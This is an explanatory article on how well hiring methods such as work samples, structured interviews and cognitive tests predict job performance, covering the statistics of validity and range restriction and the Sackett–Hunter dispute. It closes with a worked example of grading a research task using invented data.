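# Work samples, trial periods and other selection methods for research hiring

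## What does it mean for a hiring method to predict performance?

Personnel selection means choosing people for jobs using evidence that an employer can gather before they start work. Industrial and organizational psychologists have studied it for more than a century. Their basic question is whether people who do well in an interview or on a test go on to do the job well. This is harder to judge when hiring researchers, because the quality of their work can take years to become clear and the employer has to decide after a few hours with each person.

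A small research group with twelve places and 240 applicants would need 720 hours, or eighteen weeks of one person's full-time work, to spend three hours on each applicant, so in practice it will judge most of them on much less. Real programs face similar proportions. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and places about 120 fellows in a cohort, according to its analysis of its own admissions, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026). The selection ratio is the share of applicants whom an employer hires. It is 5% for the small group (12 in 240) and slightly higher for MATS.

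Suppose the group gives each applicant a short research task and marks it out of 100. A year later, a supervisor rates the work of each person hired on a scale from 1 to 10. The task score is a predictor, the general name for any score or judgment that an employer uses to choose among candidates. The supervisor's rating is the criterion, the later measure of performance against which one checks the predictor. The validity of the task is the correlation between the two, written r. A correlation of 0 means that scores carry no (straight-line) information about ratings, and a correlation of 1 means that the score fixes the rating exactly. In between, r has a handy reading: if an applicant scores one standard deviation above the average, the best guess is that their performance will lie r standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a set of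 numbers spreads.)

A test's validity depends on what it is used for. A task could have high validity for hiring experimentalists but almost none for hiring theorists.

### Ten applicants

The table shows ten invented applicants. In this example, the group hired all ten regardless of their scores, which employers almost never do, and rated each of them a year later. The link between score and rating is deliberately strong so that it is visible with so few people.

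| Applicant | Task score | Rating after a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 8 |
| B | 60 | 5 |
| C | 57 | 9 |
| D | 54 | 4 |
| E | 51 | 6 |
| F | 49 | 7 |
| G | 46 | 5 |
| H | 43 | 2 |
| I | 40 | 6 |
| J | 35 | 3 |

The correlation is .60. Even so, F came sixth on the task and then outperformed three of the five people above.

Some outcomes have only two values, such as whether a fellow finishes the program or whether a team makes an offer. For these, employers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of .5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If the group counts a rating of 6 or more as a success, the table holds five successes (A, C, E, F and I) and five non-successes, which make 25 possible pairs. The success has the higher task score in 16 of the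 25, so the AUC is .64. The curve plots the share of successes who pass a cut-off score against the share of non-successes who pass it, as the cut-off moves from high to low.

An AUC and a correlation are on different scales and are easy to confuse. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, set out how to convert between them, which depends on how common success is. By these formulas, an AUC of .70 corresponds to a correlation of about .35 when half of the applicants succeed, but only .22 when a tenth do. Splitting a graded outcome into two classes also loses information. By Salgado's figures, splitting ratings at the middle into good and bad reduces a correlation of .50 with the full range of ratings to .40.

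### Turning a correlation into odds

Few people have a feel for how strong a correlation of .33 is. The textbook description, which comes from squaring the correlation, is that the predictor "explains 11% of the variance" in performance, and that sounds like almost nothing. It is more useful to ask how often the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants will turn out to be the better performer.

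If scores and performance are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the two have a straight-line relation with even scatter around it), the answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The psychologist Dunlap published this version in 1994, building on a similar measure for comparing two groups. At r = .20, the higher scorer of two people is the better performer about 56% of the time. This rises to 61% at .33, 64% at .42, and 67% at .50.

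The formula comes from geometry. The gap between the two applicants' scores and the gap between their performances are both normally distributed, and they correlate at r, just as scores and performances do. The higher scorer is the better performer whenever the two gaps have the same sign. To find how often that happens, we can draw two lines on a flat page that cross at an angle whose cosine is r, then add an arrow pointing in a random direction. The arrow's shadows on the two lines have opposite signs as often as the two gaps do, and that share equals the angle divided by 180 degrees. At r = .50 the angle is 60 degrees, so the higher scorer is the better performer two thirds of the time. At r = 0 the lines are perpendicular, so the higher scorer is the better performer half the time.

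The ten applicants make 45 pairs, two of which are tied on the rating. In 30 of the other 43 pairs, or 70%, the applicant with the higher score also has the higher rating. The formula for r = .60 also gives 70%.

*The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, a teaching handout from East Carolina University, restates a correlation as a probability, using the correlation of .40 that Karl Pearson found in 1896 between the heights of fathers and sons. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. There is also a 63% chance that a father of above-average height has a son of above-average height, so employers can use the same formula to estimate how likely an applicant with an above-average score is to be an above-average performer. Whether lay readers understand odds better than correlations is not fully settled. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) cite research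 in which people rated probabilities of this kind as more understandable and useful than the traditional statistics, but the handout leaves the question open because people new to statistics "have some funny ideas about probabilities".

These odds are for two applicants drawn at random, but an employer with 240 applicants is mostly not choosing between random pairs. The odds improve as the gap between scores widens. With a validity of .42, an applicant who scores two standard deviations above the average has about a 74% chance of outperforming an applicant with an average score, compared with 64% for the higher scorer in a random pair. The predictor is close to useless for choosing between two finalists with nearly equal scores. How much money it saves or earns depends on how widely people differ in what they produce and on how many applicants the employer can turn away.

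The bell curve is also an assumption, and it is doubtful for some kinds of work. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, a small share of cases accounts for much of the total. If research output has that shape, the odds of picking the better of two people leave out a great deal, because picking someone slightly better counts the same as picking someone fifty times better.

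### Why the observed correlation is too low

When an employer correlates old test scores with current performance ratings, the result is usually lower than the test's true validity, partly because supervisors disagree about the same person. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and reported that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at .65 on average, with .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for others.

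 One supervisor's rating is therefore a blend of how well the person works and how that supervisor happens to see it.

The .65 is the reliability of the ratings, and it determines how much noise in them lowers the observed correlation. A single supervisor's ratings correlate .81 (the square root of .65) with the performance that supervisors agree on, so even a perfect predictor of that performance would show a validity of only .81 against them. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by .81, which turns an observed .30 into .37. They don't correct for noise in the predictor, because the employer will have to choose with the noisy score. The correction also doesn't help if supervisors agree with each other about the wrong thing, for example if they all prefer researchers who talk well in meetings.

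The other cause is range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs when a study includes only people who have already been selected. If the group had five places for the ten applicants and filled them by task score, it would hire A to E and never learn how F to J would have done. Among the five hired, the correlation between score and rating is .41, down from .60 among all ten, although neither the task nor anyone's work has changed. The standard deviation of the scores has fallen from 9.3 to 5.4, while the other things that make one researcher better than another vary about as much as before. Differences in score therefore account for a smaller share of the differences in rating.

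The five top scorers on the task average 6.4 on the later rating and the other five average 4.6, so the task was useful for choosing whom to hire. Had the group hired only A, B and C, however, the correlation would have been −.10. (With three people, chance alone can produce almost any figure.) A director looking at those three might well scrap the task, because its benefit would have come largely from screening out people the director never saw at work.

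With bell-shaped scores the narrowing is easy to calculate. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, give the spread that remains when an employer hires strictly by test score: 60% of the original standard deviation if it takes half of the applicants, 41% if it takes a tenth, and 37% if it takes one in twenty. An employer that has kept the scores of everyone who applied can reverse the effect. Let U be the standard deviation among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The corrected correlation is then

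rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

For the five hires, r is .41 and U is 1.72, and the formula returns .61, very near the .60 in the full table.

Salgado notes that the AUC falls in the same way. Among the five hires, it drops from .64 to .50, which is no better than guessing. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a real case, in which a composite application score had an AUC of .82 across the whole pool but .68 among applicants who had reached the third stage. The outcome was whether any research stream ranked the applicant, which is a decision by selectors and not yet a measure of later research. MATS attributes most of the apparent validity in the whole pool to the cut at its second stage.

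Employers want to know a method's operational validity, which is the correlation between predictor and performance among all applicants, corrected for errors in measuring performance. In an article for practitioners, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues advise correcting for unreliable ratings in virtually every study, but for range restriction only where there is a sound basis for estimating it.

Both problems are serious for a small employer. Suppose the group with 240 applicants hires the twelve who score highest on a task with an operational validity of .40, and its supervisors' ratings have a reliability of .65. Among those twelve, the group should expect a correlation of about .13 between task scores and ratings. With twelve people, chance typically moves a correlation by about .30 in either direction, so the group could easily find a negative correlation for a good task.

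### Testing applicants or testing staff

The amount of range restriction depends on how researchers ran the study. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those who are hired. Restriction can be severe if the employer used the scores to choose whom to hire, as with the five hires above, but it is usually mild if the researchers kept the scores from the employer. In a concurrent study, researchers test current staff and compare the scores with performance ratings from about the same time.

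Current staff were hired on some basis other than the new test, perhaps an interview, which limits how much hiring has narrowed the spread of their scores on it. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if an employer had hired the top 30% of applicants using a method that correlates .50 with the new test, the scores of its staff would still have 90% of the applicants' spread. The spread would narrow much only if the employer was very selective and used a method nearly identical to the new test. About 80% of the studies pooled in summaries of the field are concurrent, meaning that they test current staff. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier summaries inflated validity by correcting these studies as if they were predictive. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychology, has published an article that endorses the argument.

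Concurrent studies are cheap and quick, but they test current staff, whose situation differs from that of applicants. Staff with secure jobs have less reason to try hard or to slant their answers on a questionnaire. Some have learned on the job what the test asks for, and people who did badly and left aren't in the sample. A research group that tries a new task on its own staff learns whether its better researchers score higher, which is worth knowing before it gives the task to 240 applicants. But it doesn't learn how the task works on people who badly want the position.

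## How well do tests, interviews and work samples predict performance across jobs?

A group that hires a dozen people a year can learn very little from its own records about which hiring methods work, so it has to start from other employers' findings. Most of that evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter collected the meta-analyses of their day into one table covering 19 methods. They gave cognitive ability tests, which measure general reasoning, a central place in hiring, and other authors have cited their paper more than 6,500 times. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues reexamined the evidence, added newer meta-analyses, and lowered most of the estimates of how well the methods predict performance.

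The table shows operational validities from both reviews. The criterion is overall job performance, usually as a supervisor rates it.

| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Spread across settings (SD) | Validity that 90% of settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .19 | .18 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .13 | .23 |
| Biodata (empirically keyed) | .35 | .38 | .09 | .26 |
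| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .09 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .14 | .13 |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .20 | .05 |
| Assessment centers | .37 | .29 | .09 | .17 |
| Situational judgment tests | – | .26 | .10 | .13 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | .16 | −.01 |
| Years of work experience | .18 | .07 | .11 | −.07 |

Biodata are questionnaires about a person's history, and "empirically keyed" means that the designers score each answer by how well it predicted performance among earlier staff. An assessment center is a set of simulated work exercises, such as a mock meeting, in which trained assessors watch the candidates. A situational judgment test describes a problem at work and asks for the best response. Schmidt and Hunter also listed job tryouts at .44, but Sackett's team excluded that figure because its only source was a 1972 report on the petroleum industry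 with too little detail to check.

If two applicants are picked at random, the one who scores higher in a structured interview will be the better performer 64% of the time, according to the formula for converting correlations into probabilities. For unstructured interviews, the probability is 56%. For work samples, it is 68% using the 1998 correlation of .54, but 61% using the 2022 correlation.

The estimates fell for different reasons. The estimate for work samples now comes from a newer meta-analysis instead of an old narrative review. The old estimate for experience was based on how long people had been in their current job, which an employer can't know about an applicant, while the new one is based on relevant experience before hiring. The estimates for cognitive tests and unstructured interviews fell mainly because Sackett's team rejected earlier corrections for range restriction.

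The four methods at the top of the 2022 column all have content specific to the job. Sackett's team takes this as support for an old idea in the field, that a sample of the behavior an employer wants predicts performance better than a measure of a general trait. However, work samples and job knowledge tests assume that candidates are already trained, so they are of little use for hiring people who will learn the work after they start.

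### How far to trust a single row

Validity differs a good deal from one employer to the next, even after allowing for chance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, suggest reading the figure for structured interviews as ".42, plus or minus .24". In about one setting in ten, then, a structured interview predicts no better than the average unstructured one. Biodata has a lower average but a better worst case, and a cautious employer might prefer it for that reason. (It needs a large number of past hires to build the scoring key, which rules it out for most small organizations.)

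The spread comes partly from how carefully employers design their interviews and exercises, and partly from how they measure performance. Some ask supervisors only about the quality and quantity of work, while others also count helpfulness to colleagues.

Comparing rows of the table is also risky because the underlying studies measure performance differently. In older meta-analyses, cognitive tests had a validity of .51 and assessment centers .37. In 2017, Sackett, Shewach and Keiser examined studies that had given both to the same people and used the same measure of performance. In those studies, assessment centers had a validity of .44 and cognitive tests .22. In the separate meta-analyses, studies of cognitive tests had measured almost entirely how well people did their core tasks, while studies of assessment centers had used a broader measure of performance. Small differences between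 rows therefore mean little. Sackett's team has since raised its estimate for assessment centers from .29 to .33, because employers use them mostly for managers, whose performance ratings are less reliable.

### How a correlation of .28 became .51

The lower figure for cognitive tests has caused the most argument. Schmidt and Hunter's .51, the value for jobs of medium complexity, came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service had checked against job performance in hundreds of studies over several decades.

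In those jobs, the average observed correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was .28. Hunter first corrected for noise in the ratings, assuming that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at .60. Dividing .28 by the square root of .60 gives .36. Hunter then applied the standard correction for range restriction, using a value of 1.5 for U, the ratio of the spread of scores among applicants to the spread among the people in the study. This raises .36 to .50, which matches the published .51 apart from rounding.

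The second correction added far more than the first, and it depends entirely on the value of 1.5. Hunter had no scores for the applicants for each job, so Hunter pooled the scores of employees from all the jobs and treated the spread in that pool as the spread among applicants. But the jobs ranged from the simplest to the most complex, and the applicants for any one job are more alike than the people in that pool. Sackett and Ostgaard found in 1994 that scores in real applicant pools are on average about 10% less spread out than in the workforce as a whole.

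Sackett's team has a more basic objection, which is that no employer in the data used this battery to hire. In about 80% of the studies, researchers tested current staff, and in the rest they tested applicants but kept the scores from the employer. Hiring could therefore narrow the spread of scores only indirectly, through whatever selection methods the employer used instead.

How much narrowing should we expect? Let c be the correlation between the test and the employer's original basis for hiring. Let h be the spread that remains on that original basis among the people hired, as a fraction of the spread among applicants. The fraction of the spread in test scores that remains is

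√(1 − c²(1 − h²))

which condenses a two-step calculation that Sackett's team sets out. Take an employer that hired the top 5% of applicants on an interview, so that h is .37, and suppose the interview correlates .50 with the test. Its staff would still have 89% of the applicants' spread in test scores. The correlation enters as a square, so a moderate one has little effect.

Hunter's U of 1.5 means that the spread of test scores among staff was only 67% of the spread among applicants. The employer that hired one applicant in twenty would have needed an interview that correlated about .80 with the test to produce that difference. An employer that hired half of its applicants would have needed a correlation of about .93. The highest correlations Sackett's team could find between different kinds of selection method were around .50. Cognitive tests correlate about .30 with structured interviews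 and .38 with work samples.

Sackett's team therefore corrected only for noise in the ratings, which would have left the estimate at .36. The rest of the drop, to .31, came from using different data, not from range restriction. The team included jobs at every level of complexity, added 264 later studies of the same battery in which the average observed correlation was .21, and brought in meta-analyses from Europe and the United Kingdom. As a check, it recalculated the estimate assuming noisier ratings and that every study was restricted as in the 5% example, and got .36.

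### The dispute over range restriction

Researchers in this dispute agree that range restriction lowers correlations and that the correction formula works when U is right. They mostly disagree about how employers chose their staff decades ago, which the studies seldom recorded.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that the overall judgment of suitability employers originally used to hire applicants could plausibly correlate as highly as .90 with the test. This figure assumes that measurement noise has been removed from both, so it would be higher than a correlation between actual scores. They add that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme, citing several studies that report such rates. Algebra can't settle either claim, because both are about how employers hired in the past.

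Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, reply that they favor correction whenever the information for it exists. They accept that restriction among current staff is severe in some settings, such as when an employer hired its staff on one supplier's reasoning test and then switched to a nearly identical test from another. But they doubt that most of the studies come from such settings. Their view seems more plausible for an average across hundreds of employers, since severe restriction would be typical only if most of them had hired on something very close to a cognitive test and also turned away most applicants. This is still a judgment, and most of the records needed to test it don't exist.

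Oh and colleagues also object to the method Sackett's team used to estimate how much indirect restriction could matter. The method, called Case IV, assumes that hiring narrows the spread of people's underlying ability but doesn't change the random noise in their test scores. Oh and colleagues reanalyzed the team's figures and concluded that using Case IV made the effect of restriction look substantially smaller than it is.

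Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran defended Hunter's estimate by arguing that studies of applicants and studies of current staff find similar observed correlations for cognitive tests, which suggests that range restriction is about the same in both. Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* that this lumps together applicants whom employers chose by their test scores and applicants whose scores the employers never saw. A 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and co-authors, which separated these groups, found an average observed correlation of .34 for current staff, .30 for applicants when the employer didn't use the scores, and .26 when it did. That is the order one would expect if using the test is what mainly restricts the range, but the pattern is only suggestive because the three sets of studies may also have differed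 in other ways.

Better evidence comes from measuring the spread of scores directly, which doesn't require knowing how employers hired. Sackett's team applied Hunter's pooling method to the later studies of the battery, with the 10% reduction for applicant pools. They estimated that the spread was 6% larger among applicants than among staff, where Hunter had found 50%. For the older studies, Salgado and Moscoso reexamined hundreds of the original technical reports in 2019 and found that staff had 77% of the pooled spread, compared with Hunter's 67%. Reducing the pooled spread by the same 10% raises the 77% to 86%.

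A figure of 86% means a U of 1.16, which raises .36 to .41 under the standard formula. Case IV would give a somewhat higher value. So for the older studies, Hunter's correction looks too large, but making no correction probably gives a slightly low estimate. For the later studies, leaving out the correction makes almost no difference.

Three papers from 2025 continued the argument. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object to the 2022 ranking as a whole. Sackett's team corrected for range restriction in some methods but not others, so a difference between two methods may only reflect whether each was corrected. For example, integrity tests and cognitive tests tie at .31, but the integrity figure includes a correction and would be about .25 without it, while the cognitive figure includes none. Bobko and colleagues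 would treat range restriction the same way for every method and show how the results change under different assumptions.

They also object to ranking interviews against cognitive ability at all, because an interview is a way of collecting information and cognitive ability is a thing to be measured. An interview full of hard technical questions, for example, partly measures ability. This is a sound point about how to interpret the table, and it would hold even if everyone agreed on U. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) replied to both objections in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*. They said that by "conservative estimation" they had meant only leaving out a correction for range restriction when there is no sound basis for estimating it, and that most of the criticisms concerned other choices they had made.

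*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina, Oh, Ones, Viswesvaran and others, supports the continued use of cognitive tests in hiring and admissions. Kulikowski objected in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (2023) that the lower estimate depended on too many subjective decisions.

### Cognitive tests in this century

The studies behind the .51 are all more than 50 years old, and many of the jobs in them were in manufacturing. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools studies from the current century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average observed correlation with job performance is .16. Correcting for noise in the ratings, and for range restriction in the predictive studies, raises it to .22, with a standard deviation across settings of .11. At .22, the higher scorer of two random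 applicants performs better 57% of the time.

The dispute over range restriction can't explain most of this drop, because the correlation was already much lower before any correction. Applying both of Hunter's corrections to .16, including the disputed U of 1.5, gives only .30. Getting back to .51 would require far more range restriction in this century's studies than even Hunter estimated for the old ones.

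When an early version of the analysis appeared, Ones and Viswesvaran also suggested that its sample might be tilted toward studies in which cognitive tests did badly. By 2000 most psychologists in the field thought the value of these tests was settled, so later researchers may have included one mainly to show that some newer method could improve on it. Sackett, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, reported that the team then added more studies and compared those that had looked for such an improvement with those that hadn't. The validity of cognitive tests did not differ between the two groups, nor did it differ in unpublished studies from consultants. Sackett and colleagues called these checks preliminary at the time, but the results answer the objection fairly directly.

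The researchers who produced the new estimate suggest that the correlation fell because work has changed. There are fewer factory jobs, in which performance meant the quantity and quality of output, and more jobs in teams, where supervisors also rate people on cooperation. If ability matters less for cooperation than for core tasks, its correlation with an overall rating will fall even if it still matters just as much for the tasks. This explanation is a guess that fits the data, and nobody has tested it directly.

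Another question is what an employer wants to predict. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point to outcomes other than supervisors' ratings that cognitive tests predict. For example, ability predicts people's skill at aiming and firing a handgun better than it predicts their supervisors' overall ratings of them, which is a reason to question the ratings. Sackett's team agrees that other outcomes matter too. It still regards cognitive tests as the best available predictor of how well people learn in long and expensive training, although it had not yet re-examined that evidence for the same problems with range restriction. It also expects ability to matter more for what people can do at full effort over a short period than for what they typically do over months.

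These exceptions are relevant to research jobs, where the core task is hard and people have to keep learning. An average over all jobs may understate how useful a cognitive test is for hiring researchers. But research applicants have often already been through years of selective education, which narrows the differences in ability that a test could detect.

### Combining several methods

Most employers use more than one method. How much a second method adds depends on its own validity and on how much it repeats what the first has already shown. If two methods have validities a and b, and their scores correlate with each other at c, the best weighted sum of the two scores has a validity of

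√((a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²))

Adding a cognitive test to a structured interview improves prediction less on recent estimates than on older ones. Assuming a correlation of .30 between the two, the 1998 figures give each a validity of .51 alone and .63 together. The 2022 figures give the interview .42 alone and the pair .46. With this century's estimate of .22 for the cognitive test, the pair reaches only .43. That last comparison may slightly understate what the test adds, because part of the interview's .42 comes from a meta-analysis published in 1994 and interviews may have become less predictive too. Even so, an employer that already runs good structured interviews should expect a modest gain from a general reasoning test.

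Cognitive tests also add less to larger combinations of methods on the new estimates. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of six methods together: cognitive tests, structured interviews, biodata, integrity tests, situational judgment tests and a measure of conscientiousness. Dropping the cognitive test reduces validity from .66 to .46 on the older estimates, but only from .61 to .56 on the new ones. The structured interview has the largest weight in the new combination, at .39, compared with .38 before.

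Combining methods also offsets much of the drop in the estimated validity of each one. The team averaged the validity of every possible set of one to five methods, excluding situational judgment tests, and got .51 with the old estimates and .47 with the new ones.

*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) extends the analysis of these six methods to the trade-off between validity and adverse impact, a lower hiring rate for one group than for another. On average, Black applicants in the United States score .79 standard deviations below White applicants on cognitive tests and .23 below on structured interviews. In the 2024 analysis, leaving out cognitive tests generally reduces validity little or not at all and substantially reduces adverse impact. Employers had long believed that reducing adverse impact by giving the tests less weight would greatly reduce validity.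 To hire Black applicants at 80% of the rate for White applicants, a common benchmark, an employer would still have to give up some validity, though less than psychologists had thought. Replacing a cognitive test with a work sample may not reduce adverse impact much, since the estimated gap on work samples is .67.

A small research group is unlikely to reach .56 or .61. Those figures come from combining the averages of separate meta-analyses and finding the weights that fit them best, and critics doubted that any real employer would use all six methods. A group with twelve hires also has too little data to work out its own weights. But it loses little by putting its interview ratings and cognitive test scores on the same scale and averaging them. The 2022 figures imply a validity of .45 for that average, compared with .46 for the best possible weights.

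## What makes a work sample or structured interview informative?

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell argued that employers should judge applicants by samples of the behavior a job requires. They criticized the use of tests as signs, where a high score on a reasoning or personality test indicates some trait that the employer hopes will lead to good work. According to *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991), they advised employers to search an applicant's past work for examples of the required behavior first, and to set a work sample only if there are none. For an experienced researcher, the first sample is therefore a paper they have already written, provided the employer can tell which parts were theirs.

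In 1974, Asher and Sciarrino proposed that a test predicts job performance better the more closely it matches the job, point by point, so a miniature version of the job should outperform a test of any single ability. In their review of more than 60 studies of work samples, 43% of the correlations with job performance exceeded .50 for motor tasks, such as repairing a gearbox. Verbal tasks, such as writing business letters, are closer to most research tasks, and only 21% of their correlations exceeded .50.

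Asher and Sciarrino acknowledged that these results may have explanations other than close matching. A work sample may mainly pick out people with more experience, or it may show how someone approaches a problem, which separate ability tests miss. Gordon and Kleinman, who studied police recruits, suggested that people who want the job try harder on a task that looks like it. The explanation matters for test design because a research task that uses the group's own software and mostly measures experience will favor people who already know the software over people who would be better after six months.

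A test that closely matches the job can also fail to predict performance. In 1971 Inskeep gave sewing machine operators three tests modeled on shirt-making, one of them on a real machine geared to run more slowly. The scores correlated −.02, −.06 and −.08 with the operators' piece-rate earnings. Smith suggests that earnings may have been a poor measure of performance. A performance measure can also be too similar to the test. Robertson and Kandola found a median correlation of .75 between decision-making exercises and later performance in an assessment center, but they warned that figures like this may only show that two similar tests give similar results.

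### Why the estimate for work samples fell

The old figure of .54 comes from *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984), which reanalyzed Asher and Sciarrino's review. The reanalysis gave averages of .62 for motor tasks and .45 for verbal tasks, and .54 is about halfway between them. So even on the old evidence, an employer of researchers should have expected a figure nearer .45.

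Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, re-examined the earlier studies and found that some of the "work samples" were tests of job knowledge, or asked people what they would do instead of having them do it. Some studies had compared only the highest and lowest thirds of the people tested. Dropping the middle third widens the spread of scores, which inflates the correlation, whereas range restriction lowers it. With bell-shaped scores, a correlation of .40 rises to about .47.

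In other studies, the person who judged job performance had also run the work sample or knew the scores. Roth and colleagues found six such correlations, which averaged .69. Without the faulty studies, the average observed correlation was .26, or .33 after correcting for noise in the performance measures.

A small research group could easily repeat that last mistake. If the person who grades the task also supervises the new researcher, their rating of the researcher a year later will partly reflect the grade they remember. It is better to have other people grade the task and not tell the supervisor the scores.

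The validity of work samples showed no clear trend with job complexity, on a scale that placed scientists at the top. This is mildly reassuring for research employers, although the result averages over many kinds of work.

### Candidates who have not learned the job

All but one of the correlations that Roth and colleagues pooled came from people already doing the job rather than from applicants. Experience could inflate those correlations, since staff who have been there longer may both do the task better and get higher ratings. Range restriction could lower them, and too few studies reported the information needed to correct for it. The pooled estimate of .33 could therefore be too high or too low, and it is weak evidence about people who have never done the work.

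A recent graduate may do badly on a task because they have never seen the method it uses, and a month of work might fix that.

A work sample can test how well candidates learn. In 1979 Reilly and Manese studied a "minicourse" of 40 to 60 hours for telephone switching repairers, designed as a sample of a six-month course. They recorded how long people took and how well they scored on the lessons. A research group could do something similar in half a day by giving every candidate a short tutorial on an unfamiliar method and then a problem that needs it. Candidates who already know the method would have an advantage, so the group should choose one that few of them will know.

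### What structure adds to an interview

*The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) counts twelve meta-analyses that compared structured with unstructured interviews, all of which favored structure. But researchers use the word "structured" loosely. The most complete list of what structure involves (Campion, Palmer and Campion, 1997) has 15 components, some about what the interviewer asks and others about how the interviewer judges the answers. Levashina and colleagues found that 104 interviews described in later research used about six of the 15 on average. Nobody has established whether six is enough, or what each further component adds.

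A job analysis comes first because it determines the questions. The employer works out what people in the post do and how good and bad performers differ. If the members of a research group agree that their best colleagues catch their own mistakes early, for example, they could ask each candidate to describe a result the candidate believed that turned out to be wrong, and how they found out.

Asking every candidate the same questions makes their answers comparable. Otherwise a candidate may get a higher rating just because the interviewer asked them easier questions. Of the 104 interviews, 74% asked every candidate the same questions and 71% were based on a job analysis.

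An anchored rating scale describes the kind of answer that earns each score. For the question about a mistaken result, a 5 might go to a candidate who designed a check that could have proved them wrong, and a 1 to a candidate who still can't explain an error that somebody else found. About two thirds of the interviews had anchored scales.

Using several interviewers can average out their individual quirks, but only if they rate independently. If they talk before writing down their scores, the first person to speak may effectively set everyone's rating. Of the interviews, 45% had multiple interviewers, but only 4% had a rule against discussing candidates between interviews. Some researchers would also limit small talk at the start, because interviewers form impressions before asking any planned questions.

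The type of question also matters. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) pooled results for 86,311 people. Questions about what a candidate would do in a given situation predicted better than other job-related questions, which in turn predicted better than questions meant to assess psychological traits. This roughly fits Wernimont and Campbell's argument.

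Employers often use one interview to rate several qualities. Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025), in *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*, examined how well interviews predict performance when they are aimed at particular qualities, including those behind task performance (the core work) and contextual performance (such as helping colleagues). According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), their sample had more than 30,000 people, and interviews explained 9% of the variation in job performance, with low accuracy for both task-specific and broader skills. That 9% corresponds to a correlation of .30, at which the higher-rated of two random candidates performs better 60% of the time, though the article treats it as a damning result. An interviewer who scores "rigor" and "collegiality" in the same half hour should expect modest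 accuracy on each and give little weight to a one-point difference between them.

### Building and grading a research task

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, says that its candidates usually take a paid work test after some basic screening and before any interview. Staff grade the test without knowing who wrote it, and generally advance only candidates who meet a standard set beforehand. Most roles have two or three tests. The early ones check baseline skills such as writing, and the later ones are more open-ended so that candidates can show judgment and creativity.

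Open Philanthropy also pays people to try out new tests, because early versions have sometimes caused applicants needless work and stress. Some tests went through several versions in a year. Its recruiting manager now typically has candidates type answers into a form instead of submitting cover letters, whose formatting made them hard to anonymize. The organization found that impressive résumés did a "surprisingly bad job" of predicting test scores. This shows that résumés and test scores carry different information, but not which better predicts later work.

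The research group with twelve places might apply these ideas as follows. Each candidate receives a short write-up of the claim that a new training method makes a language model better at mathematics, along with results on 400 problems. The data are flawed because the new method was tried mostly on easier problems. Candidates have two hours to write a page on whether the claim holds and what experiment to run next, and the same rules on using AI apply to everyone. Two graders score each anonymous answer with this guide.

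| Part | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Accepts the claim | Notices the easier problems | Estimates how much of the gain they explain |
| Analysis | Compares the wrong things | Makes the right comparison | Also shows how uncertain the result is |
| Confidence | Conclusion goes far beyond the data | Conclusion fits the data | Also names a result that would change it |
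| Next experiment | Weak idea | Good idea | Excellent idea |

Graders can give 2 or 4 points for answers in between. The group tries the guide on eight candidates, with these invented results:

| Candidate | First three parts, grader 1 | First three parts, grader 2 | Next experiment, grader 1 | Next experiment, grader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 13 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| L | 11 | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| M | 12 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
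| N | 9 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| O | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| P | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The two graders' totals correlate at .54. The first grader's scores put M in a tie for first place, while the second's put M fifth. Most of the disagreement is in the last part of the guide, where the scores correlate at only .17, compared with .71 for the other three parts together. People interpret "good idea" differently. The group could give 5 points only for an experiment whose result would depend on whether the method or the easier problems caused the gain. It should then check agreement again on about thirty answers, because eight are too few to give a reliable figure.

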